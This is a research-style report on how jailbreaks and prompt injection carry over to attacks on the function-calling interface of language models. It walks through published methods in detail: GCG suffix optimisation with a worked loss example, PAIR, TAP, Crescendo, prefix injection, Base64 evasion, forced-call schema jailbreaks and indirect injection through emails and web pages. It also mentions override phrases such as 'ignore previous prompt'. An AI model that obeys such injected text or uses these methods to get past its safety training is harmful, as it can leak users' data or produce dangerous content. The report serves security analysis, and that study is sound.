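# Prompt injection and jailbreaking as precedents for attacks on the function-calling interface of language models

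## What are jailbreaking, prompt injection and function calling?

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a jailbreak, an attacker gets a model to produce or do something that its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an application passes to its model, and the model follows them against the wishes of the application's developer or user. Researchers first studied both as attacks on chat, where the worst outcome was usually harmful or unwanted text.

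Function calling lets a language model write the name of a function and the values to run it with, and a program then runs it. The function might search the web, change a customer record or send a message. Many sources call this "tool use" or "tool calling". Function calling gives attackers more to gain from a successful attack and more places to put text that the model will read.

### One sequence of tokens

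A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces a whole answer.

Everything that can influence the answer, apart from the model's fixed weights, therefore sits in that one sequence, called the context. The model has no separate input for instructions it must obey. Applications mark parts of the context with special tokens for different roles, such as system, user and function result, and developers train models to give some roles priority over others. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is learned behaviour that no mechanism guarantees.

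Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes an experiment in which researchers reworded attack text so that it looked less like the text a model associates with a given role marker, but kept the same meaning for a human reader. The average attack success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers call the underlying weakness "role confusion". The model seems to infer whose text it is reading partly from the text's style, which an attacker can choose.

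### A function call in four steps

Suppose a developer builds an email assistant with two functions, one that reads the user's inbox and one that sends a message. The user asks it to summarise today's mail and to tell a colleague, Dana, whether Thursday is free. *The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete call as four steps, which in this example look roughly like this.

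1. The developer's program assembles the context. It sends the model the user's request along with a schema for each function, meaning the function's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters. For the sending function, the parameters might be a recipient, a subject and a body. The model never sees the code of the function, only this text about it.
2. The model writes a call. To get today's mail, it outputs the name of the reading function and an argument, here today's date. The call is ordinary model output in a format that a program can parse.
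3. The program executes the call. It looks up the function and runs it, typically with the user's own access rights.
4. The program places the function result in the context, here the text of today's messages, and the model continues from there. It can answer the user or write another call. In this case it writes a second call, to the sending function, with Dana's address and a sentence about Thursday.

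A single request can go round this loop many times, and each round adds text that influences the next one.

The model does not execute calls itself, so the program can still change or block a call between the second and third steps. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a check at this point could test: whether the call fits the schema, and whether anyone has authorised this operation, with this information, for this purpose and destination. A message that sends the user's whole inbox to a stranger fits the schema, because it has a recipient, a subject and a body. The user may never notice it, because many interfaces show only the final answer or a short summary of what the assistant did.

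### Who can write into the context

By the time the assistant writes to Dana, its context holds text from several parties who may not know or trust one another.

| Text in the context | Who writes it | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role markers and any default system text | The provider of the model | The formatting around each message |
| System prompt | The developer | Instructions to help with the user's mail |
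| Function schemas | The author of each function, who may be the developer or an outsider | Descriptions of the reading and sending functions |
| Request | The user | Summarise today's mail and write to Dana |
| Earlier calls and answers | The model, though the program usually stores them and sends them back | The first call, with its date |
| Function result: structure | The author of the function | Field names, timestamps, error messages |
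| Function result: content | Anyone who can put text where the function looks | The subject and body of each email |

The last row stands out because the sender of an email needs only the user's address, not an account with the assistant or access to its software. The user has asked the assistant to read the mail, so the sender's words enter the context as a normal part of the task.

The parties in the table are roles, and one person can hold several. A member of the public who uses a finished email assistant writes only the request. Someone who pays for direct access to a model through its programming interface (API) is developer, user and function author, and can write every schema as well as the request. Wu and colleagues study this kind of attacker. We cannot infer directly from their results what an outsider with an email address could do, or from studies of malicious emails what an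 API customer could do.

An obvious response is to label each piece of text by its source, and Dong and colleagues tested something close to this. They put a task, a privacy policy, an invented user profile, a memo influenced by the attacker and a required output format into one labelled prompt. The policy restricted what the model could copy from the profile, and the memo included a claim that the task required the protected details. All five model configurations put protected details into their function-call arguments in at least some sessions. The calls were only text and nothing left the laboratory, so the experiment measures what models propose, not real leaks.

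### Call modes and outside functions

The developer can also control whether the model calls a function. By default, the model decides. Other settings require it to call a function of its choice, require a particular function, or prevent it from calling any. Wu and colleagues listed three providers' settings in 2024, and the settings' names may have changed since.

| Mode | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
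|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | auto | AUTO | auto |
| Some call required | required | ANY | any |
| Named function required | function | No separate mode; ANY with a single permitted function has the same effect | tool |
| No calls | none | NONE | Not listed |

In a forced call, a setting makes the model call a function instead of answering in text. A developer might use this to sort every incoming email into the same fixed categories. Forced calls also interfere with the usual way a model declines, which is to write that it will not help. Schemas can also make individual parameters mandatory, so that a call without a value for them fails. Wu and colleagues conclude that under both constraints the model cannot refuse the call and has to supply relevant content in the argument. That seems slightly too strong, since a model could in principle write its refusal into the argument, though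 it would take experiments to find out how often models do this.

In the simplest case, the assistant's developer writes all the schemas. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets other people supply them. An application connects to an outside server, which provides a list of functions with their names, descriptions and parameters. The application puts that list into the model's context, and when the model writes a call to one of the functions, the application passes the call to the server. If the user of the email assistant connects a calendar server, the assistant can check the calendar for Thursday before it writes to Dana, and its developer doesn't have to write any calendar code.

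The drawback is that the author of the calendar server now writes text that the model reads, along with the description of the email-sending function, before choosing any call. Hiding instructions in the calendar's description, an attack known as tool poisoning, could therefore affect what the assistant does with email even if the model never calls the calendar.

### Two definitions, and a dispute about them

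People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Riley Goodside publicised the first prompt injections in 2022, and Willison named them. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications that work by joining untrusted input to the developer's trusted prompt. Jailbreaking is a class of attacks on the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined.

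Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type a fragment of a command and make the database run it. Parameterised queries are a good remedy because they send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the text can't be run as part of the command. Language models have no clean equivalent, because instructions and untrusted text end up in the same sequence of tokens.

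Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-attack competition HackAPrompt, used to consider jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. He explains in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that a discussion with Willison and others changed his mind. He now describes injection as overriding the developer's instructions and jailbreaking as getting past the model's safety mechanisms. He adds that jailbreaking involves no developer instructions. That seems too narrow, because most public chatbots have a system prompt, and a user who talks one into giving dangerous advice has still jailbroken it.

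Fogel (2025), in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, accepts Willison's distinction but reports that the authoritative catalogues of AI security risks from OWASP and MITRE both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. He is right about OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. Its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which includes every jailbreak that someone types. According to the tutorial site Real Python, the entry also explicitly classifies jailbreaking as the form of injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August 2026. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the new edition classifies jailbreaking as a subset of direct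 injection, which comes from the user or someone with the user's access.

The claim about MITRE does not match the current (July 2026) version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public database of attack techniques against AI systems. It lists LLM Jailbreak and LLM Prompt Injection as separate techniques at the same level. It divides injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms (a triggered injection waits for some event or user action), and jailbreaking is not one of them. MITRE revised the jailbreak entry in May 2026, five months after Fogel's post, so he may have relied on earlier wording. The current entry also includes jailbreaks that an attacker achieves by modifying a model's weights, which cannot be a subset of prompt injection because they involve no injected prompt.

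MITRE's accounts of prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Its description of direct prompt injection includes a user who misuses the model to generate harmful content, and its list of common jailbreak strategies includes telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. An analyst could reasonably classify the same message as either.

Much of the disagreement comes from sorting attacks by different criteria. OWASP groups them by what the attacker supplies, which in both cases is crafted input. Willison groups them by what the attack breaks, which is more useful to someone choosing a defence. In an example from Fogel that fits the email assistant well, an incoming email asks for any reply to include the subject lines of the user's last ten messages. A model has no safety reason to refuse, since listing subject lines is normal for an email assistant. The instruction is a problem only because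 of who wrote it. A filter that looks for role-play, encoded text and other typical signs of jailbreaking would probably miss it, and a model with excellent safety training might still follow it. The example holds even though Fogel works for a security vendor with an interest in selling more than one kind of protection, and even though, as he concedes, subtle jailbreaks can also lack obvious signs.

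The two attacks can also occur together. A user who gets a model to write a phishing message by presenting the request as a scene in a novel has jailbroken it without injection. An incoming email that makes an assistant forward private mail is an injection, and it need not involve a jailbreak. If an incoming email uses the same fictional framing to get a phishing message sent to the user's contacts, the attack is both.

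Willison's test is especially helpful for function schemas because they can carry either attack. An API customer who writes a schema to get forbidden content from a model is attempting a jailbreak, since the attack doesn't need any trusted party's text. If the author of an outside calendar server hides instructions in a function description, the attack is an injection, because the application joins that text to the developer's prompt. Both attacks use the same part of the context, but they have different victims, and different people are in a position to stop them.

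From here on, this report follows Willison's usage. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to produce or do something its safety training should make it refuse. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in untrusted text so that an application's model follows them against the developer's or user's wishes. It is *indirect* when the text reaches the model through content it retrieves, such as an email or web page. A *prompt attack* is a jailbreak or prompt injection that arrives in the user's message and targets the model's text answer. A *function-calling attack* enters through a schema, an argument, a function result or the history of earlier calls, or targets the call itself.

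### Attack success rates

Researchers report nearly all the evidence on these attacks as an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Definitions of "attempt" and "success" vary between studies, and the choice of definition can change the ASR substantially.

Wu and colleagues tried to extract harmful content on 50 topics and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was a jailbreak. One version of the attack per topic succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Pro 58% of the time. When they tried up to five versions per topic and counted any success, the rate rose to 86%. The lower rate is closer to what a single attempt achieves, and the higher one to what a moderately patient attacker achieves. If the five attempts were independent, each with a 58% chance of success, at least one would work 1 − 0.42⁵ ≈ 99% of the time. The observed rate was well below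 that, which suggests that some topics were consistently harder than others.

Small samples add uncertainty. With 50 topics, each topic accounts for two percentage points of the rate, and a rough 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 44% to 72%. A judge that is too lenient or too strict also shifts the rate, and a larger sample doesn't correct that.

Dong and colleagues used a different measure, counting an attack as successful if a protected detail from the invented profile appeared in the model's arguments, whether or not the content was harmful in itself. Success rates ranged from 20.8% to 75.0% across model configurations, each tested in 24 sessions. Disclosure also varied with the wording of the privacy policy, from 66.7% of sessions at the weakest policy level to 26.7% at the strongest. The 26.7% figure is an average across models that differed widely. At the strongest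 level, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions.

The two studies differ in their models, the attackers' powers, the number of tries and what counts as harm, so the results of 86% in one and 75% in the other don't show that jailbreaks work better than attacks on privacy. Comparisons within a single study are much safer, particularly when the researchers keep the model, requests and judge the same and change only whether the request arrives through chat or through a function call.

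## What did the early attacks on prompts establish?

Prompt injection was reported some months before it had a name. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about an injection that worked when GPT-3 was classifying text. NCC Group, a security consultancy, names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it. The report stayed private, so most developers first heard of the problem when Riley Goodside posted his examples on 11 September.

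Goodside gave GPT-3 a prompt that asked for a translation from English into French, followed by the text to translate. The text contained an instruction to disregard the request and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. He then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and that it must not follow them. The warning came before the attack and described it almost exactly, but the model processed it as just more text in the context and output the taunt again.

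A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped it might have a similar remedy, an API that took instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already did this, and that injections in its data input still worked. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook apparently got around that with text that imitated a finished translation and then gave new directions for the next one. In April 2023, Willison added that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

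Prompt injection needed so little skill that people did it for fun. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and users soon got it to recite its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The following day, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

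OpenAI later responded by training models to rank the system prompt above other text, a method it calls the instruction hierarchy. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first model in OpenAI's API to use the method. As Willison recorded, an attacker known as Pliny the Prompter published a working injection within about a day, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger concluded that system instructions were still not a security boundary. These individual cases show that the training could fail, but not how often it did.

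### Hijacking and leaking

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic measurements that November in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and attacked each with short handwritten instructions. The attacks aimed either at *goal hijacking*, which makes the model print a chosen string instead of doing its task, or at *prompt leaking*, which makes it print the developer's instructions. A program called PromptInject assembled the attacks from interchangeable parts so they could change one part at a time.

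| What they varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hijacking, by model | ada 13.8%, babbage 29.5%, curie 23.8%, davinci-001 30.5%, davinci-002 58.6% |
| Hijacking, by length of the separator before the attack | none 43.6%, 4 characters 52.2%, 10 characters 58.6%, 20 characters 56.4% |
| Hijacking, by string to print | harmless 70.0%, two hostile strings 58.6% and 49.3% |
| Leaking, by wording of the request | print the prompt 2.9%, spell-check it 12.1%, reworded spell-check 23.6% |

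The separator is a run of characters that makes the developer's text look as if it has ended. It raised the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, although it contained no instruction. Attempts to leak the prompt worked much better when disguised as an ordinary text task than when given as a direct order. A plain request to print the prompt worked on about one application in 35, while a request to spell-check the same text worked on almost a quarter.

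Perez and Ribeiro conclude from the first row that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the trend is uneven, as attacks worked less well on curie than on the smaller babbage, and most of the rise comes from a single model. Skill at following instructions seems to me a more plausible explanation than general capability, since a model that follows the developer's instructions better would also follow the attacker's better. Five models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

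Those models and percentages are long out of date, but other researchers kept the two goals. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025) still divides attackers' intentions into goal hijacking and prompt leaking, but it defines hijacking more broadly. It includes any case in which the user's input makes the model pursue a goal other than the one in the system prompt, whereas Perez and Ribeiro counted only the printing of a particular string.

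Their test cases also seem to have stayed in use. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reuses 35 test cases, apparently the same ones, against two open models. It adds a useful control, first checking whether the model gives the desired output without manipulation. The instruction to ignore what came before now also appears in lists of attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a model that screens for attacks, lists it among ways to corrupt an agent's memory, alongside forged function results.

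### The attack moves into retrieved text

In all of these cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never needs to use the application.

To test the idea, they built a chat application on OpenAI's models with functions for searching the web, fetching a page, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The application described each function to the model in its opening prompt, much as a function schema does today. In one demonstration, an incoming email written in English was in effect a computer worm. It made the model look through the user's address book and send the same instructions to the contacts, whose own assistants might then read them.

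Another attack survived a restart because the model had stored part of the injection in its notes. After the restart, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes. In a third attack, the model fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the attack after it had begun.

Greshake and colleagues also attacked a real product, Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser. They hid instructions in the page's code, where a visitor would not see them. In one attack, they told the model to replace the letters in its search queries with lookalikes from other alphabets. The user saw a normal query, but the search engine returned useless results. A search query is an argument to a search function, so this was already an attack on arguments. In another attack, they told the model not to search at all, which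 often worked, though not consistently.

Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered the user's messages without filtering what the model retrieved.

The paper reports no success rates, and its demonstrations, which ran with prepared content or on local pages, show only what was possible. Greshake and colleagues say that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, which suggests that the attacks weren't fragile. But injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became much less effective inside larger programs.

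They correctly warned that because the model decides when to call other software and what to send it, attackers could manipulate both the inputs and the outputs of those calls. Willison, who credits Greshake's team with the term "indirect prompt injection", worried most about the growing number of ways to combine plugins, an early way for ChatGPT to call outside functions.

By 2024 researchers were finding such attacks in widely used products. Willison describes one that the security company PromptArmor found in Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's chat messages. An attacker could post text in a public channel that made the assistant show a user a link containing a secret from a private channel. If the user clicked the link, it sent the secret to the attacker. In October of that year, Rehberger put a one-line request on a web page to download and launch a program. A demonstration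 version of Claude that could operate a computer visited the page, made the file executable and ran it, without anyone having to click on anything.

### Two reasons safety training fails

Many jailbreaks had meanwhile spread through social media. The best known was DAN, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions. There was little explanation of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes.

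*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* calls the first failure mode *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the first two objectives. In prefix injection, the prompt asks the model to start its answer with cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuse in the next sentence, so the model goes on to answer. A related attack, refusal suppression, forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain.

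Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of these instructions mattered. When they replaced the agreement with a greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the rules in the second attack, so that the prompt invited apologies, the model produced no forbidden content for any request in the dataset. The original attacks evidently did not work just because the prompts were odd or long.

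The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so it can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused to say how to cut down a stop sign when they asked in English, but answered when they encoded the question. Injection attacks can use the same gap. Greshake's team hid one of its Bing Chat injections in Base64. In 2024 someone extracted Microsoft Copilot's system prompt by asking for it in a letter-shifting cipher, although the prompt included an instruction to refuse.

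Wei and colleagues ran their main test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and added 317 that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They didn't look at the larger set until they had finished designing the attacks. Attacks based on the two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 from the companies' testing. Those 32 should have been the hardest, since the companies had used such examples to improve their safety training.

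The experiments show that attacks designed around the two causes work, and that removing the relevant words makes the attacks fail. This doesn't quite prove that the causes are correct, because the experiments don't show what happens inside the model. The theory is still much more useful than a list of old attacks, because researchers can use it to design new ones.

Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger won't solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, and a more capable model may understand even more kinds of text that its safety training misses. They want safety mechanisms to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their claim about scale is a prediction about later models, so their results can't settle it. A 2026 Axios article on US export controls and Anthropic's models, quoted by Willison, said that "perfect jailbreak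 resistance may be impossible", but this is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement.

### Jailbreaking as an optimisation problem

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023), published in July 2023, the same month as *Jailbroken*, showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix to a harmful request and improves it one token at a time. GCG relies on the same weakness as prefix injection. Zou and colleagues found that a model that began its response with an agreeable phrase restating the request usually went on to answer it.

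GCG needs a number that measures how close a suffix is to producing that opening. Let x be the request, s the suffix and y₁, …, yₘ the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly this opening:

L(s) = −log P(y₁, …, yₘ | x, s) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sum on the right has one term for each token of the opening, conditioned on everything before that token. A lower loss means a more probable opening.

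1. Choose the target opening and start with an arbitrary suffix.
2. Compute the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each token in the suffix. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if a different token stood in that position.
3. For each position, make a shortlist of the replacements with the most promising estimates. A typical shortlist has 256 tokens.
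4. Pick a batch of single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting suffix and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

The fourth step is necessary because gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is never a small change. The estimates are accurate enough to narrow down the candidates but not to identify the best one.

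Suppose the target opening has three tokens, and with the current suffix the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole opening is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the loss is −ln 0.009 ≈ 4.71. The search tries two swaps. Swap A changes the probabilities to 0.10, 0.6 and 0.9, for a product of 0.054 and a loss of 2.92. Swap B changes them to 0.01, 0.8 and 0.95, for a product of 0.0076 and a loss of 4.88. Swap B makes the second and third tokens more likely, but it halves the probability of the first, so the loss rises. The search keeps swap A, which makes the opening six times as probable as before. If later swaps bring the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to about 0.18 and the model will write the opening about 84% of the time.

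Nearly all of the difficulty in this example is in the first token, where the model could begin either to agree or to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues explain the attack similarly in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, comparing the probability that the model opens with a refusal to the probability that it opens by agreeing.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, but this limited the attack less than expected. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix against many requests and two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, at the same time. The suffix also worked on several other open models and on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, though its success rate was much lower on Claude 2 than on GPT-3.5. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, the slides for a talk on the method, Wang, Zou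 and colleagues joke that the attack has two steps: attacking an open model, then pasting the result into a public chatbot.

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a defender can filter them out by measuring how improbable a text is and rejecting anything too strange. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which proposes a more readable successor, says that existing defences easily detect GCG suffixes and that attacks on language models have had limited practical impact despite extensive research. The paper's case for a new method depends partly on GCG being inadequate, but its objection to gibberish is sound when the attacker has to get past a filter.

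Gibberish can also help an attacker who needs to fool a human. A 2024 attack called Imprompter took a readable instruction telling a chatbot to send personal details from a conversation to an outside server, and used GCG to turn it into a string that few people would understand. Willison explains that a user might then paste in the string from a website offering useful prompts without realising what it did. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) applies GCG-style optimisation to goal hijacking, and looks for a single suffix that works across many prompts. GCG-style optimisation can therefore produce injections as well as jailbreaks.

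Developers have tried to remove the weakness that both GCG and prefix injection depend on. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, published in 2025, proposes training models to refuse even when part of an unsafe answer is already written, and to unlearn harmful knowledge. According to its abstract, the two measures together make models much more robust against a wide range of jailbreaks. If such training works well, a model may still refuse after an agreeable opening, so an attacker has to optimise for something other than that opening.

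### Letting another model write the attack

GCG needs access to a model's weights and produces nonsensical text. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao et al., 2023) avoided both problems with PAIR, a method in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model generates a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacking model then uses the whole exchange, including the score, to improve the prompt. PAIR often succeeds in fewer than 20 attempts, and its prompts are in ordinary language, so a filter for improbable text is little use against them.

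PAIR improves one prompt at a time and can get stuck on a poor idea. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) introduced TAP, in which the attacking model writes several variations at each step. TAP discards the variations that have drifted from the original request, sends the rest to the target, and develops only those with the best scores.

In a conversation, the attacker can also avoid ever making the full request. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, call this Crescendo. The attacker starts with an innocent question about the topic and asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the model has just written. No single message has to look harmful. By the end, the model has written most of the objectionable material in the context itself, and the most natural continuation is more of the same. Competing objectives probably explain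 part of this, with the model's earlier answers having the same effect as the agreeable opening.

### What later researchers took from this work

Of this early work, the explanation by Wei and colleagues applies most directly to function calling. A forced call, like refusal suppression, removes the usual way to write a refusal, but it does so through a software setting rather than an instruction the model might ignore. If developers do most of their safety training on conversations, function arguments could also be like Base64, a format the model handles competently but has rarely learned to refuse in. Neither prediction is certain to hold, because developers can train models on function calls too.

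The framings of the early attacks were the easiest part to reuse because they are plain language. An attacker can put a false ending, a fictional role or a disguised spell-check into a function description or result as easily as into a message.

To attack function calling, later researchers changed GCG's target from an agreeable opening to a function name. They also used both GCG and TAP to write text for function results. A function name is in some ways a better target, because a call to the attacker's function may be all the attacker wants. An agreeable opening is only a means of getting a harmful answer, and the model can still refuse after writing it.

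Function calls also change how attacks are scored. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, lists the attack success rate as a measure for prompt injection, prompt leaking and optimised attacks. Perez and Ribeiro could score goal hijacking by looking for a particular string in the output. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and deliberately didn't grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness, so a response could count as a jailbreak and still be useless to a criminal. With function calls, a program can check whether the model called the attacker's function, which leaves little room for dispute. Deciding whether the text in a function's argument is harmful still takes a judge, with the same problems as in jailbreak scoring.

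The success rates of the early attacks are a poor baseline for function calling. The attacker in *Jailbroken* could type messages but couldn't change the system prompt or the conversation history. An API customer can change both, and can also force the model to call a function.

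## Is a model easier to jailbreak through a function call than through chat?

An early attempt to jailbreak GPT-4 through its functions didn't work. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, a wider test of new OpenAI features, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) checked whether GPT-4 gave more weight to text from a function or an uploaded document than to text from the user. If it did, an attacker could use a function to give the model permission to misbehave.

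They tried this in three ways. First, they gave the assistant a function that supposedly checked whether a request was safe to answer but in fact approved everything, and told the assistant always to trust the verdict. GPT-4 passed a harmful request to the function, received approval and refused anyway. When the user asked about this, it said that the function had returned "safe" but that this seemed to be a mistake. In the second attack, the user supplied only a number, and a function returned the harmful request stored under that number. GPT-4 was no more willing to answer than when it received the same requests in chat. In the third, an uploaded company policy told the assistant to answer every question, however unethical, and GPT-4 still refused.

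Wu and colleagues later explained these failures by saying that Pelrine's team designed three functions, used the harmful behaviour as the functions' argument, and looked for the jailbreak in the model's final reply. They are right about the final reply, which matters most for their own work, but the rest of their description is inaccurate. Only the first attack passed the harmful request as an argument. In the second, the request came back as a function result, and the third relied on a document rather than a function.

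Pelrine and colleagues recommended repeating the test on future models, because training a model to use functions might accidentally create the weakness they had looked for. Another of their experiments suggested a better place to look for it. They built a GPT-4 assistant for an imaginary food delivery service and got it to propose SQL injection attacks on its own ordering function. The assistant at first declined to run them, but after the user claimed to be working in a test environment, it called the function ten times, each time with an attack string in the argument.

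### Putting the harmful text in the argument

In a 2024 paper that appeared at the COLING conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues directly targeted the arguments of function calls. They wrote a schema for a function that supposedly helps with a novel, with a required parameter for a text on a harmful subject that a character needs. The parameter's description asks for an agreeable opening, a technique taken from Wei and colleagues' prefix injection, and sets a minimum length because models tend to write short arguments. The user's message only tells the model to call the function, and a forced call makes the model fill in the parameter.

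The experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues assembled for their work on adversarial suffixes. For each request, another language model suggested five suitable kinds of text, such as a tutorial or a plan, and the attack had one version for each kind.

| Model | Forced call, one try | Forced call, up to five tries | Same text in chat | Model decides whether to call |
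|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 88% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 4% | 32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

The average success rate is 85% with one try and 97% with up to five. All six models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the controls in the last two columns still help explain why the attack succeeded.

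Wu and colleagues also tested three chat attacks that disguise a harmful request as a code-completion task. With five tries, the function attack succeeded more often than all three on every model. With one try, it succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 92% for the chat attack CodeChameleon, and both reached 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even in 2024, chat attacks could match the function attack on some models, but on Claude 3 Sonnet the best of the three reached 52%, well below the function attack.

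A further test showed that attacks on the final reply can work. The function returned a code word, and the user's message told the model to print the function's argument if it saw that word. GPT-4o printed harmful content for 80% of the requests with one try and 96% with up to five. It had already written the harmful text in the argument and only had to repeat it. Pelrine's team may therefore have failed because their attacks didn't get GPT-4 to write the text beforehand, not because they looked in the wrong part of the output.

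### Forced calls or weak training?

Wu and colleagues propose two main causes: models may have had less safety training on function arguments than on chat, and a forced call takes away the option of declining.

To test the first cause, they pasted the schema and the request into an ordinary chat message. The success rate fell to 12% or less on all three models they tried, which they took as confirmation. To test the second, they kept the schema in place but let the model decide whether to call the function, and the success rate again fell sharply.

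The chat test doesn't isolate the first cause. It removes the argument that the model would have filled in, but it also removes the forced call and moves the attacker's text from the schema to the user's message. The other test, which compares forced with optional calls, is cleaner because it changes only whether the call is forced. Comparing optional calls with chat is a better way to measure the effect of having an argument to write in.

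On GPT-4o, making the function call optional cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 2%, so forcing the call seems to explain nearly all of the attack's success. The rate in chat is 12%, but the difference between 2% and 12% is one request against six and could be chance. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the call optional cuts the rate by 64 percentage points to 34%, or 17 requests out of 50, compared with none in chat. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate drops by 54 points to 32%, compared with 4% in chat. Forcing the call therefore had the largest effect on all three models, and the function interface apparently had an effect of its own on Claude and Gemini. This is an inference from three models and one schema, and Wu and colleagues don't separate the effects in this way.

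The paper mentions a third, secondary cause, which is that the filter in Google's API for Gemini missed the function attack. The filter checked the model's input and output. It stopped 34% of the harmful requests in the CodeChameleon test and 30% in the test of ReNeLLM, another chat attack. It stopped none in the function attack test, even though the schema described the harmful subject and the argument contained the harmful text. Perhaps the filter didn't examine the schema or the argument. The result dates from 2024, and Google could have fixed the problem since.

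### Refusing inside an argument

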